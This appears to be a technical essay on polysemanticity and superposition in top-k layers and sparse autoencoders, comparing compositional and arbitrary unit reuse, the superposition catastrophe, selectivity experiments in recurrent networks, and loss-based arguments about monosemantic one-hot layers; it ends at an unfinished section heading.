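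A hidden layer with one winning unit per memory can't store more memories than it has units. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) presents a network whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. In this network, memories that share components have similar hidden activity, so high capacity doesn't require reusing units arbitrarily across memories.

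### From a memory to a hidden layer

Like Willshaw's switches, the weight matrix after a top-k layer turns a set of active units into an output. If switches connect a layer with 8,192 units and k = 8, as in Korznikov and colleagues' language model, to 8,192 output units, Willshaw's formulas give a capacity of about 411,000 pairs with one spurious unit per recall. Each unit then belongs to about 400 patterns. Training would strongly favour sharing units if a model had to memorise that many arbitrary pairs in one layer.

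However, a stored pattern differs from a feature because it is a whole state of the network, which can represent several features. Unit A of the colour-and-shape layer belongs to three patterns but means only "red". A unit that belongs to 69 patterns could likewise have a single meaning if all 69 inputs had something in common. In Willshaw's calculation they have nothing in common, because it assumes random patterns. The calculation shows that arbitrary reuse can work, but it is not evidence that training would produce it rather than a more meaningful code.

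The capacity also depends on whether the patterns are random. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) points out that the usual Hopfield rule is designed for uncorrelated patterns. A rule that accounts for correlations can store up to N correlated patterns without errors. Inputs such as sentences are full of correlations, so a trained network may store many more or far fewer patterns than the formulas for random patterns suggest.

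Associative memories also usually recall one pattern at a time. Suppose we activate two of the 6,931 input patterns together, and they share no units. An unrelated output unit now receives input from ten of the 20 active units on average, because half its switches are on. With the threshold still at ten, about 580 of the 980 unrelated units would become active. A hidden layer often has to represent several features at once, so the capacity for single patterns is a poor guide to how many features it can use.

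*Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) studies a memory that holds many items at once. The memory gives each symbol a random vector, transforms the vector to mark the symbol's position in a sequence, and adds up the results. To read a position, it undoes that position's transformation and picks the symbol whose vector matches best. The other items in the sum act as noise. With 10,000 units and 27 symbols, their formula implies that a sequence of 500 symbols can be read with about 98 per cent accuracy per symbol.

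The summed memory can store only about half a bit per unit, while a Willshaw network of 1,000 units can store several hundred bits per unit because it keeps its patterns in a million on-off connections. The summed memory has only its current activations. Frady and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to learn its own vectors, but it did no better than random vectors. Their sequences were random too, so they had no regularities for the network to learn. The codes were not limited to k active units, so half a bit per unit is a guide to what activations can hold in general and may not be the capacity of a top-k layer.

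An associative memory has to keep all its patterns distinct, while a hidden layer only has to reduce the training loss. When a task depends only on whether a verb is in the past tense, a language model can use the same unit for thousands of verbs. This also works for a verb that wasn't in the training data, whereas a memory that gives each verb a random code would have nothing stored for it. When the task depends on arbitrary facts about individual verbs, the model has to distinguish the verbs, and the storage capacity argument applies again.

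## Units reused by rule and units reused arbitrarily

A layer can represent fewer objects if each unit must keep one meaning, as a larger version of the colour-and-shape layer shows. This top-k layer has 16 units, with k = 2, and receives one object at a time. With one unit per object, it can represent 16 objects, and only one of the two allowed units is active. If eight units stand for colours and eight for shapes, it can represent 8 × 8 = 64 coloured shapes. If any pair of units may stand for any object, it can represent 16 × 15/2 = 120 objects.

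| Scheme | Objects | Objects per unit | What one active unit shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per object | 16 | 1 | the object |
| Colour units and shape units | 64 | 8 | its colour or its shape |
| Arbitrary pairs | 120 | 15 | one of 15 unrelated objects |

In both shared schemes, each unit is part of many codes, but units are polysemantic only when the pairs are arbitrary. In the colour-and-shape layer, the eight objects that activate the red unit are all red. Keeping one meaning per unit reduces capacity by less than one bit, from 6.9 bits for a choice among 120 objects to 6 bits for a choice among 64. The 56 pairs that the colour-and-shape layer leaves unused consist of two colours or two shapes.

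Counting the labels that fit a unit can therefore mislead. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives the example of a latent that matches "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat". If each label can have only one latent, this one looks polysemantic, but it may mean "yellow" while other latents represent the body part.

### Composition and superposition

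Olah calls the colour-and-shape strategy "composition" and the use of arbitrary combinations "superposition", and gives a counting argument for why they compete. Without a limit on activity, 16 on-off units have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 states. They can represent only 16 features if the features can occur in any combination, because each extra feature doubles the number of states needed. If only one feature occurs at a time, each needs a single state, so the units can represent 65,536 features, though a later layer needs a non-linear function to retrieve them.

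Most real features lie somewhere in between. They combine, but many combinations never occur, and a network can use the unused combinations to store something else. In the 16-unit layer, no coloured shape uses a pair of colour units, so a network could activate "red" and "blue" together to represent a trumpet. If it used the two-shape pairs as well, it could store 56 unrelated objects alongside the 64 coloured shapes. The red unit would then respond to eight red objects and to seven that have nothing to do with red. One of Thorpe's codes mixes the strategies differently, using units A and B together for "green" and D and E together for "square", so single units are polysemantic while colours and shapes still combine freely.

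The schemes also differ in which sets of objects a single later unit can pick out using a weighted sum and a threshold. With one unit per object, it can pick out any set, because each object has its own weight. With one unit per colour and one per shape, it can pick out everything red, or red squares alone, but it can't pick out red circles and blue squares while excluding red squares and blue circles. Each of these pairs activates the same four units once each, so the weighted sums of its two objects add up to the same total. Both objects in one pair therefore can't be above the threshold while both objects in the other are below it.

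With arbitrary pairs, a later unit can still detect any one object, but properties that many objects share are much harder to detect. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of the 120 objects is edible. A weighted sum can separate only about 3 × 10¹⁵ of the 1.3 × 10³⁶ possible sets of pairs, so one later unit has practically no chance of detecting which objects are edible. Coin-toss properties are also practically impossible for one unit to read from the colour-and-shape layer, but it can detect "red" there with a single weight. If arbitrary pairs represent the coloured shapes instead, the pairs for red shapes are as scattered as those for edible objects, so "red" becomes just as hard to detect.

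Reuse by rule also helps a later unit generalise. Suppose the unit must learn the prices of 64 glass beads, where colour and shape each add a fixed amount to the price. Learning from 15 beads, such as all the red ones and all the round ones, is enough for it to get the other 49 right. With arbitrary pairs, a later unit can also fit its 16 weights to 16 suitable objects, but there is no reason for its answers on the remaining 104 to be right. Changing the weights for one object also changes the answers for the 28 others that share a unit with it. Olah warns that people credit distributed representations with both good generalisation and room for more features than neurons, although the first comes from composition and the second from superposition.

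### Telling the two kinds of reuse apart

One test is whether a unit has the same effect regardless of which other units are active with it. Every unit passes this test directly after a top-k layer, because it always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation. The test is informative only further downstream, or if we compare the inputs that activate the unit alongside each of those other units.

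*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a mixed case. Each latent is a product of two parts, so the same part appears with several partners. Combined with one partner, one of these parts keeps only its meanings related to instruments, as a logical AND would. Combined with a partner about necessity, the same part produces latents for therapy and treatment, which looks more like adding meanings than intersecting them. Quirks of the data or of the descriptions could also explain the pattern.

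Another test is to train a readout for "red" on circles and squares, then try it on red triangles, a combination withheld from training. The readout should work if the layer has a red unit and fail if the pairs are arbitrary. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on autoencoders for image embeddings. They left one image class, tench (a fish), out of training, and combinations of the learned latents could still partly detect it.

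*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that linear probes and sparse autoencoders both fail to generalise to new combinations. It also explains why accurate reconstruction is not enough to identify the features. If the activations equal Az, where z lists the features and A is a matrix, they also equal (AM)(M⁻¹z) for any invertible matrix M. Without a sparsity requirement, the same activations therefore have infinitely many decompositions.

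A researcher can also try to predict a combination from its parts. This works fairly well for the embeddings in vision-language models, although these have no top-k limit. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) finds that a composite concept's vector in these models is often close to a sum of vectors, one for each factor.

The natural prediction is that a phrase activates the union of its words' latents, so "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" and those for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found that sufficiently wide autoencoders come close to this on artificial data with 70 known features. They then tested language models on 200 nouns, adding up to five adjectives to each, and typically 20 to 60 per cent of the latents active for the noun alone switched off.

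In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active earlier in the network, so some of the information may have moved. Latents may be lost because specific ones replace general ones, as when a latent for "yellow shovel" replaces the one for "shovel". Bolik and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because autoencoders designed to prevent such replacement lost latents in much the same way.

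Bolik and colleagues point out that a top-k layer can't pass the union test if its k places are already full, because every new active unit has to displace an old one. A colourless square in the 16-unit layer might activate the square unit and, weakly, a second unit. Adding a colour would then displace that second unit, even if every unit had one clear meaning. So a lost unit is poor evidence of arbitrary reuse in a top-k layer, and the other two tests are more useful.

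### Random weights followed by a top-k step

An untrained top-k layer has no learned meanings, and the fruit fly's sense of smell works roughly like one. *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* (Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha, 2017) describes a model in which 50 input channels feed 2,000 nerve cells called Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell adds up the signals from about six randomly chosen channels, so each channel feeds about 240 cells. A single inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5 per cent. The remaining 100 or so cells form the odour's tag, which the fly uses to learn whether to approach or avoid that odour.

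A Kenyon cell responds to any odour that drives its six input channels strongly enough to place it among the most active cells. Those odours need not share a chemical or behavioural property. The tag as a whole is still useful, because similar odours such as methanol and ethanol share many cells, while two random odours share few. The fly can therefore generalise a learned response from one odour to another by their overall similarity, without any single cell having a meaning.

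Dasgupta and colleagues also used the method to search for similar items in a standard set of image descriptions. With untrained weights and four active units per tag, keeping the strongest units (the top-k step) gave a retrieval precision of 32.4 per cent, compared with 17.7 per cent for units picked at random in advance.

Dasgupta and Tosh (2020), in *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations*, prove that a linear readout from such a layer can approximate any continuous function of the input if the layer is wide enough. The readout is simple. Each unit's weight is the average value of the function over all the inputs that activate the unit, and the estimate is the average weight of the k active units. If the function doesn't change too quickly and k is large enough, the error is at most proportional to

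(4k/m)^(1/(d − 1))

where m is the number of units and d the number of input dimensions.

The proof works because each unit in a very wide random layer responds only to inputs close to its own weight vector. Such a unit is selective for a small region of the input space, although the region's position doesn't depend on the data. This complicates using random layers as an example of unselective units, but the selectivity requires an enormous number of units. With 50 input dimensions and a fixed k, halving the bound requires multiplying the number of units by 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion.

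In a network the size of the fly's, with 5 per cent of units active, each unit is active over a very wide region of inputs. If the weight vectors point in random directions in 50 dimensions, a unit is active for inputs up to about 77 degrees from its own vector, so two nearly opposite inputs, 150 degrees apart, can activate the same unit.

Random weights also leave units unused. Dasgupta and Tosh consider inputs that all lie on a circle in d-dimensional space, with k = 1. Only about m^(1/(d − 1)) of the m units are ever active, which is roughly 100 out of a million in four dimensions. They prove much better bounds when the weight vectors come from roughly the same distribution as the data. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) finds that the guarantees for random weights are weak when the layer is only a few times wider than its input, and that learning the weights helps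 most in that case.

At practical widths, then, the top-k operation doesn't create units with recognisable meanings, so any such units in a trained top-k layer must come from learning.

### What trained autoencoders reuse

Sparse autoencoders offer some evidence that learned parts recur by rule. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the output vectors of the 49,152 latents in an autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 Small. The second autoencoder had only 2,304 parts and had to rebuild each vector from about four of them, so each part recurs in about 85 latents on average.

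Many of the parts have recognisable meanings. The latent for Albert Einstein splits into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. To test this more widely, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance.

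The parts found by the second autoencoder explain only 55 per cent of the variance in the vectors, and some are puzzling, such as a part for Californian cities in the latent for the Android operating system. However, the parts closely resemble the latents of ordinary autoencoders of similar size, and replacing them with those latents did little damage. The same direction can thus be a latent in a small autoencoder and part of many latents in a large one, as one would expect if the reuse follows a rule.

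Clarke reports in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* that some autoencoder latents for GPT-2 Small are active together in clusters that jointly describe something, such as a position within a web address. Some clusters combine meanings and others resolve ambiguous language. The clusters become smaller and rarer as the autoencoder gets wider, perhaps because common combinations can then have their own latents.

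Clarke's two summaries differ in emphasis on whether these latents can be understood individually. *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* calls them largely interpretable on their own, while *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* (Clarke, 2024) says that only some of the subspaces they jointly describe make sense one latent at a time.

Zhang and colleagues go further and interpret co-active latents as a set. They define a concept as a set of examples. A latent corresponds to all the inputs that activate it, and several latents together correspond to the inputs that activate all of them. A latent that activates on a broad, mixed set of inputs can then still be useful, because requiring the other latents to be active too rules out inputs that don't belong to the concept.

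In one artificial data set, the target concept was a cluster of points surrounded by other clusters. The best single latent of a top-k autoencoder detected it with an F1 score of 0.441, while three latents together reached 0.958. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of examples found, and 1 is perfect. But for 12 of 15 real concepts, which were image classes and review ratings, a single top-k latent scored best. In autoencoders with a plain ReLU, several latents together scored best for 13 of the 15.

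Zhang and colleagues suggest that competition explains the difference. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. A top-k latent is also off wherever k other latents are stronger, so competition can make the region where it is active more selective. This is direct evidence that a top-k limit can help single units match human concepts, though the shape of that region depends on what the other latents have learned.

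Sets of latents seem to matter more for finer distinctions. Zhang and colleagues examined autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B and found no single latent that matched "begins with a space and a capital letter". At best, two latents together did. Intersecting a latent for forms of "add" with one for verbs about sorting gave "add", "insert" and "delete". Some other intersections meant nothing, even though the latents were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance, so co-occurrence alone is not a sign of composition.

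*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared latents with the basic units of meaning in HowNet, a dictionary in which experts break concepts down into parts. A few latents directly matched one of these basic meanings. More often, several latents from different layers represented a basic meaning together, and the combination matched it much better than any single latent did.

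### Is "red square" one feature or two?

An autoencoder could represent the 64 coloured shapes with 16 latents, two of them active for each object, or with 64 latents, one active for each object. Leask and colleagues argue that a sparsity penalty favours a separate latent for each combination, because fewer latents are then active. A top-k limit has no such penalty, but it also tends to favour separate latents, because using one active latent for an object instead of two leaves another of the k free to represent something else.

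*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports this outcome in networks whose true features are known. The autoencoders learned the combinations instead of the underlying features, regardless of the learning rate or sparsity coefficient. The networks had only two hidden dimensions, though, so the result may not hold for large models.

If colours and shapes are the real features, a "red square" latent is an error. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) tries to prevent such errors by training both autoencoders together and penalising latents that the second one can easily rebuild. In GPT-2 Large, this reduced the average correlation between latents' activity by 7.5 per cent and raised the average interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, only 51.6 per cent of matched latents scored higher, and the reconstruction error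 rose by 9.3 per cent.

The clearest successes came from splitting latents that had mixed different senses of a word, such as "too" in "too hot" and "me too". Those splits are easier to justify than splitting a latent for red squares into one for red and one for square. Levinson concedes that "Einstein" may deserve its own latent.

Being able to read "red" from a layer doesn't settle whether the layer has a red feature. If the layer has one unit per coloured shape, a linear probe can find "red" by adding up all the units for red objects, but Olah would not say that the layer has a red feature. Zhang and colleagues instead count any set of inputs that activates a latent as a concept, and hold that polysemanticity exists only relative to human vocabulary. Their view is a useful warning against assuming that networks share our categories, but it would also count 15 unrelated objects that activate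 the same latent as one concept, which makes it hard to say what is wrong with the arbitrary scheme. The tests of transfer and constancy still distinguish that scheme from composition.

A more practical criterion is whether the network does anything with the combination that it wouldn't do with the parts. If the effect of a red square is just the effect of red plus the effect of square, a separate feature for red square adds nothing. But a red octagon on a road sign means "stop", which follows from neither the colour nor the shape. If a network uses all three, separate features for red, octagon and stop would be useful, but with k = 2 one of them would have no active unit of its own.

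## Reading several features at once: the superposition catastrophe

Suppose a layer has four units and uses two of them to represent each feature. Feature A activates units 1 and 2, B activates 3 and 4, C activates 1 and 3, and D activates 2 and 4. A and B together activate all four units, and C and D together activate the same four with the same strengths. A later layer of any size can't tell the two cases apart because it receives identical input.

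Four units have six possible pairs, so the layer could represent up to six features, each readable when it is present alone. If two features are present, there are 15 combinations but only five sets of active units. Activation strengths can separate 12 of the combinations, because a unit that two features share is twice as active as the others. The other three combinations all activate the four units equally, so they can't be told apart.

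Christoph von der Malsburg described this problem in 1986, and psychologists call it the superposition catastrophe. "Superposition" here means overlaying several patterns of activity, not representing more features than there are units. The problem disappears if each feature has its own unit, but the layer can then represent only four features.

### Readable features, unknown pairings

Giving each feature its own unit doesn't solve a related problem called binding ambiguity. *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) gives an example from Frank Rosenblatt's 1961 work. A network has one unit each for "triangle", "square", "top" and "bottom". A triangle above a square activates all four, and so does a square above a triangle, so a later layer can tell which features are present but not which shape is where. In the colour-and-shape layer, a red square with a green circle is indistinguishable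 from a red circle with a green square.

Martin treats Rosenblatt's example as a case of the superposition catastrophe, but the remedy is different. If the features themselves are unreadable, giving each one its own unit helps. If only the pairing between them is lost, the layer needs conjunctive units, which represent combinations such as "triangle at the top". This takes many units, because the layer needs one for every combination.

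### Networks that remember lists of words

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) tested whether the need to hold several things at once makes units selective. They trained recurrent networks, which read input one step at a time and carry activity from each step to the next, on lists of one, three, five or seven words. Each network had 200 hidden units. After each list, it had to activate the output units for all the words at once, regardless of order.

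Each word had three letters from an alphabet of 30. A hidden unit's selectivity for a letter was its lowest activation for any word with that letter minus its highest activation for any word without it. Its selectivity for a word was its activation for that word minus its highest activation for any other word. Bowers and colleagues counted a unit as selective if its selectivity was above 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also counted units that switched off for one word or letter.

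According to Martin, networks trained on single words from a vocabulary of 30 rarely had any selective units. Networks trained on seven-word lists with heavily overlapping inputs had selective units for 21 of the 30 words on average. When the vocabulary grew to 300 words, which was more than the number of hidden units, units became selective for letters instead. Networks trained on single words had no letter units, those trained on three-word lists had six on average, and those trained on five or seven words had 28.

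In a follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) required the network to recall the words in order and also tested it on words it had never seen. When the network learned lists from a vocabulary of 300 words, 33 of the 200 units had a letter selectivity above 0.1. No units did when it learned lists from a vocabulary of 30 words, or single words from either vocabulary. Five repetitions gave the same pattern.

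So co-activation alone was not enough. Bowers and colleagues think the network trained on 30 words resolved ambiguous patterns by guessing the most likely familiar words. That would explain why it failed badly on new words, while a network trained on the same 30 words one at a time got 81 per cent of new words right. With 300 words, there were too many familiar combinations for guessing to work. The network learned letter units, which also let it recall new words.

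The larger task also took more training, which might have produced the selective units. To check this, Bowers and colleagues made the single-word task harder by reducing the number of hidden units. With only ten, the network needed 10 million training trials but still had no unit above 0.5.

Activation sparsity changed little. In the networks trained on lists, a word activated about 20 per cent of the hidden units above half strength with the small vocabulary and 14 per cent with the large one, yet the number of selective units rose from none to 33. This is the main evidence for the hypothesis that co-activation, more than sparsity, pushes units toward single features. However, nobody varied sparsity directly in these experiments, so they don't show what a hard limit would do, only that selective units can develop in a fairly dense layer.

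Bowers and colleagues also removed the selective units one at a time. On average, the network failed on about a quarter of the words containing the removed unit's letter and on almost none of the others. Removing one of the units for "i" made it fail on every word containing that letter. But removing the only unit for "x" had no effect, even though its selectivity was 0.86, so other units must have carried information about "x".

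### A failed replication

Martin trained similar networks and got very different results. The table shows the average number of letter-selective units for the 300-word vocabulary, with accuracy in brackets. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what information it keeps or discards.

| Words per list | Bowers and colleagues | Martin, simple recurrent network | Martin, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
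| 1 | 0 (100%) | 0 (100%) | 0 (100%) |
| 3 | 6 (95%) | 0 (98%) | 0 (100%) |
| 5 | 28 (80%) | 0 (78%) | 0 (99%) |
| 7 | 28 (20%) | 1 (29%) | 0 (98%) |

Martin's networks had almost no letter units, even though Martin counted any unit with positive selectivity, a much more lenient threshold than 0.5. With the smaller vocabulary, some units were selective, but no more for long lists than for single words. Only about a third of these units kept the same meaning at every position in the list. Bowers and colleagues tested their units only on single words, so some of their "letter detectors" may have had other meanings later in a list.

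Some selective units may also be left over from the random initial weights. When Martin used the same large initial weights as the original study, trained networks had about 22 word-selective units and comparable untrained networks had about 20. One unit in an untrained network reached 0.498, just short of the original threshold. But untrained networks had almost no units that separated one letter from the rest across all 300 words, so the 28 letter units in the original study were probably learned.

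Martin's networks failed to learn with the original optimiser and starting activity, so this was not an exact replication, and it doesn't show that the original result was wrong. But the LSTM recalled 98 per cent of the seven-word lists without any letter units, so selective units are not necessary for the task.

### Why shared codes can be enough

The four-unit example is extreme because its codes use every possible pair of units. Suppose instead that each of 300 words has a random set of 40 units out of 200, roughly the density that Bowers and colleagues measured with the small vocabulary. A list of seven words activates about 158 units, but it activates all 40 units of a given absent word only about once in 20,000 lists, so a wrong word would appear in about one list in 70. Words with letters in common would probably have more similar codes and cause more errors, but a shared code can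 clearly represent several words at once. Sparse codes with small overlaps cause even fewer errors, and the 505 five-unit codes on 101 units allow error-free reading of up to four features.

Trained networks seem to combine representations in roughly this way. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives an example in which the sum of the representations of an elephant and a pink ball approximates the representation of an image with both.

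A network can also avoid superimposing patterns. Bowers and colleagues describe how a network could alternate between patterns for John and Paul, so that only one is active at a time. In other memory models, the connection weights link each word to a position in the list, and the network recalls the words one after another. Timing and position can also solve the binding problem, since features of the same object can share a time or position. Language models partly do this already, because they compute each layer separately for every token (a word or part of a word).

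### Selectivity without co-activation

If co-activation were the only cause of selective units, feed-forward networks that process one item at a time shouldn't have any. In *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, Vankov and Bowers (2017) report results that mostly fit this prediction. They trained networks to match random inputs to random outputs under 36 conditions, and no unit had a selectivity above 0.3. Grouping the inputs into 50 categories made no difference.

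A network with 500 hidden units learned 400 photographs of faces, ten for each of 40 people. About six units became selective for individual people when all ten photographs of a person had the same output, but none did when each photograph had its own output. Vankov and Bowers say they have no good explanation for this.

Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, found selective units more often. Usually up to 10 per cent of the hidden units were selective for one of ten classes, although the threshold for counting a unit as selective was only 0.05. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, greatly increased the number of selective units at high rates, from an average of 18 without dropout to 74 when it switched off 90 per cent of the units. Noise can therefore make units selective even when the network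 never has to represent two items at once.

In this experiment, the members of each class shared a block of input values. When Gale and colleagues randomly erased about 40 per cent of the block, the selective units disappeared. Martin found something similar with handwritten digits, where shuffling the labels of eight of the ten digits reduced the units' average selectivity from 0.50 to 0.29, on a different measure with a maximum of 1. Units seem to specialise more readily when they have a common property to detect, as they do with letters.

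How selective a unit appears also depends on the measure. In Martin's digit networks, some units scored 0.98 or 0.99 on a measure based on the threshold that best separates one class from the others. The same units would score zero on Martin's version of the gap measure, because a few images fell on the wrong side. Vankov and Bowers report that most units were unselective in all their experiments, so even the positive results involve a mixture of selective units and shared codes.

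### Shared neurons and confused attributes

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, looked for a link between neurons shared by several features and errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and has no top-k limit. They made 500 images of one to five simple objects, drawn from five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each of 24,576 neurons in the image encoder, they calculated how often each feature appeared in the 30 images that activated the neuron most. One neuron, for example, responded to circles, squares and the colour pink.

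Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues then calculated a sharing score for each pair of features. Pairs with higher scores tended to have more similar representations in the model's output, and a simple classifier confused them more often. They call the correlation weak and say that future work should establish a more direct causal link.

The sharing score is also a poor measure of sharing. It adds up the two features' shares of each neuron's response across the 1,000 most selective neurons. If one neuron responds only to red and another only to squares, the two neurons add 1 + 1 = 2 to the score. If both respond equally to red and to squares, they add (½ + ½) + (½ + ½), which is also 2. A high score may therefore mean only that many of these neurons respond to one feature or the other. Visual similarity could also explain both the shared neurons and the confusion.

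The classifier's errors are not binding errors either, because they concern which feature is present, not which object has it. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues show a binding error separately. They gave CLIP the caption "a green square" with an image of a red square and a green circle, and the regions that influenced the match included both objects. But a network with one neuron for "green" and another for "square" could make the same mistake. Showing that shared neurons cause these confusions would require changing those neurons and seeing whether the errors change.

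### What this predicts for top-k layers

With k = 2, the four-unit layer can represent any one of its six features, and the limit doesn't favor using one unit per feature. But if A and B are both present, the limit keeps only the two strongest of the four units they activate. If those are units 1 and 2, the layer represents A and loses B. If they are units 1 and 3, the layer produces the code for C, which isn't present. Raising k to 4 keeps all four units but brings back the original ambiguity. With one unit per feature, k = 2 is enough to represent any two features.

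The pressure toward one feature per unit should therefore grow with the number of features present together, and this source of pressure should vanish when each input has only one. Sharma's project at Imperial College London reached a compatible result for recurrent networks on a recall task. When features are very sparse, a non-linear network does best by packing most of the features it needs into half of the available space. Training on one thing at a time may also have a drawback. Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani, in *Standard feedforward neural nets cannot support cognitive superposition*, argue that ordinary feed-forward networks can't represent several concepts at once if they learned them separately.

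The relevant count is the number of features later layers need to read at once, which can be smaller than the number in the input. The word-list networks had to report every word, but a language model only has to predict the next token and may be able to drop or merge many features without much loss. None of the networks in these experiments had a top-k layer, so the prediction still needs a test that keeps k fixed and varies how many features the network must report at once.

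## One winner at a time: the loss argument and codebook networks

With k = 1, no combination of active units can carry a meaning, so single units should be easier to interpret than under any other limit. If the active unit also always has the same strength, a layer of n units has only n states, so it can't hold more than n distinguishable features. This rules out superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes models that the AI company Anthropic trained with such "one-hot" activations. These models still had polysemantic neurons.

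Bricken and colleagues had expected monosemantic models to be possible but to perform much worse. After these experiments they called the approach "fundamentally non-viable". They give no details of the one-hot models, such as their size, their number of neurons or the share of neurons that was polysemantic, so their published case rests mainly on a short calculation.

### Four features and one neuron

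Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, averaged over all tokens. Suppose every input has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature always comes before its own token. The layer has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Without the neuron, the model does best by giving each token a probability of ¼, for a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

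If the neuron is on only for A, the model assigns probability 1 to the correct next token a quarter of the time and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time. The loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, even though superposition is impossible here.

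The rest of the network can also use the neuron being off as a signal, so the example is equivalent to a one-hot layer with two units. In the first arrangement, one unit represents A and the other represents B, C and D. Neither arrangement avoids polysemanticity, because four features have to share two units, and the loss only determines how they are divided.

### More features and more units

The calculation extends to N equally common, mutually exclusive features and n one-hot units. A unit that serves g features leaves the model guessing among g tokens, so it contributes (g/N) ln g to the loss. Because g ln g rises faster and faster as g grows, large groups are disproportionately expensive and equal groups are best. They give a loss of

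ln(N/n)

The most monosemantic alternative dedicates n − 1 units to one feature each and leaves the last unit for everything else. Its loss is

((N − n + 1)/N) ln(N − n + 1)

The table compares the two for 100 features. Where 100 doesn't divide evenly, the groups are as equal as possible.

| Units | Loss with equal groups | Loss with dedicated units and one catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 4.10 |
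| 50 | 0.69 | 2.01 |
| 90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

With ten units, the dedicated layout has nine monosemantic units, but its loss is only slightly below the 4.61 of having no layer. Splitting the features into equal groups, one per unit, gives a much lower loss but no monosemantic units. With 90 units, the best layout has ten units that serve two features each and 80 that serve one. Once there are as many units as features, sharing no longer lowers the loss.

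With one winner, a layer needs a separate unit for each combination of features. If the next token depends on both the topic and the grammar of a text, and there are 100 possibilities for each, the layer needs 10,000 units to represent every case. Even a wide one-hot layer in a language model will therefore almost always have too few units.

Unequal frequencies change the best layout. Breiman (1996), in *Some Properties of Splitting Criteria*, worked out the two-group case for decision trees, which sort data by repeatedly splitting it in two. The entropy criterion for choosing a split amounts to the same calculation as the on-off neuron's loss. The best split makes the two groups' total frequencies as close to equal as possible, so a feature that makes up half of the data gets a group to itself. If 100 features follow Zipf's law, with the i-th most common feature occurring in proportion to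 1/i, the best layout for ten one-hot units gives only the two most common features units of their own.

Balance also does little to determine which features should share a unit. In a small simulation with ten classes with random frequencies, Breiman found about 40 ways to divide the classes into two groups so that one group held between 49 and 51 per cent of the data. All of these are almost equally good under the entropy criterion.

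### Squared error

The result depends on the loss function. Suppose the model instead has to output N numbers, with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and trains on squared error. For a unit that serves g features, the best output is 1/g for each of their tokens, which gives a squared error of 1 − 1/g. Averaged over all the features, the loss is

1 − n/N

The group sizes cancel out. With 100 features and ten units, the loss is 0.90 whether the units share the features equally or nine units take one feature each and the tenth takes the rest. In the four-feature example, the loss is 0.50 either way, so a polysemantic neuron does not lower it.

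When frequencies differ, squared error is lower with dedicated units. The expected squared error in this setting equals the Gini criterion for decision trees, and Breiman proved that the best split under that criterion separates the most common class from all the others. Suppose A makes up 28 per cent of the inputs and B, C and D make up 24 per cent each. Squared error is 0.48 if A has its own unit and the other three share one, compared with 0.50 if the inputs are grouped into two pairs. Cross-entropy is lower for the pairs, at 0.69 compared with 0.79.

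Bricken and colleagues cite two earlier studies of squared error. In one, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger trained small networks to recover 512 features from 64 input numbers. Networks with 1,024 neurons became mostly monosemantic or mostly polysemantic depending on the learning rate, and their losses were indistinguishable. This result is only loosely related to the calculation above, because the networks had more neurons than features and about eight features were present at a time.

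The other study, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), calculated how a network should divide limited space among features of unequal importance. The most important features each get a full dimension, less important ones share, and the least important get nothing. Sharing becomes more worthwhile as features become sparser. So squared error can also produce polysemantic units when several of them can be active at once. But under the same kind of loss, the 50-neuron network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had the opposite outcome, learning half its features perfectly and ignoring the rest.

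Bricken and colleagues conclude that architectural changes can't make a language model fully monosemantic, because language models don't train on squared error. Sparse autoencoders do, so sparsity can still help them. The loss argument therefore applies to a top-k layer inside a language model but not directly to a top-k autoencoder.

### Which features should share a unit

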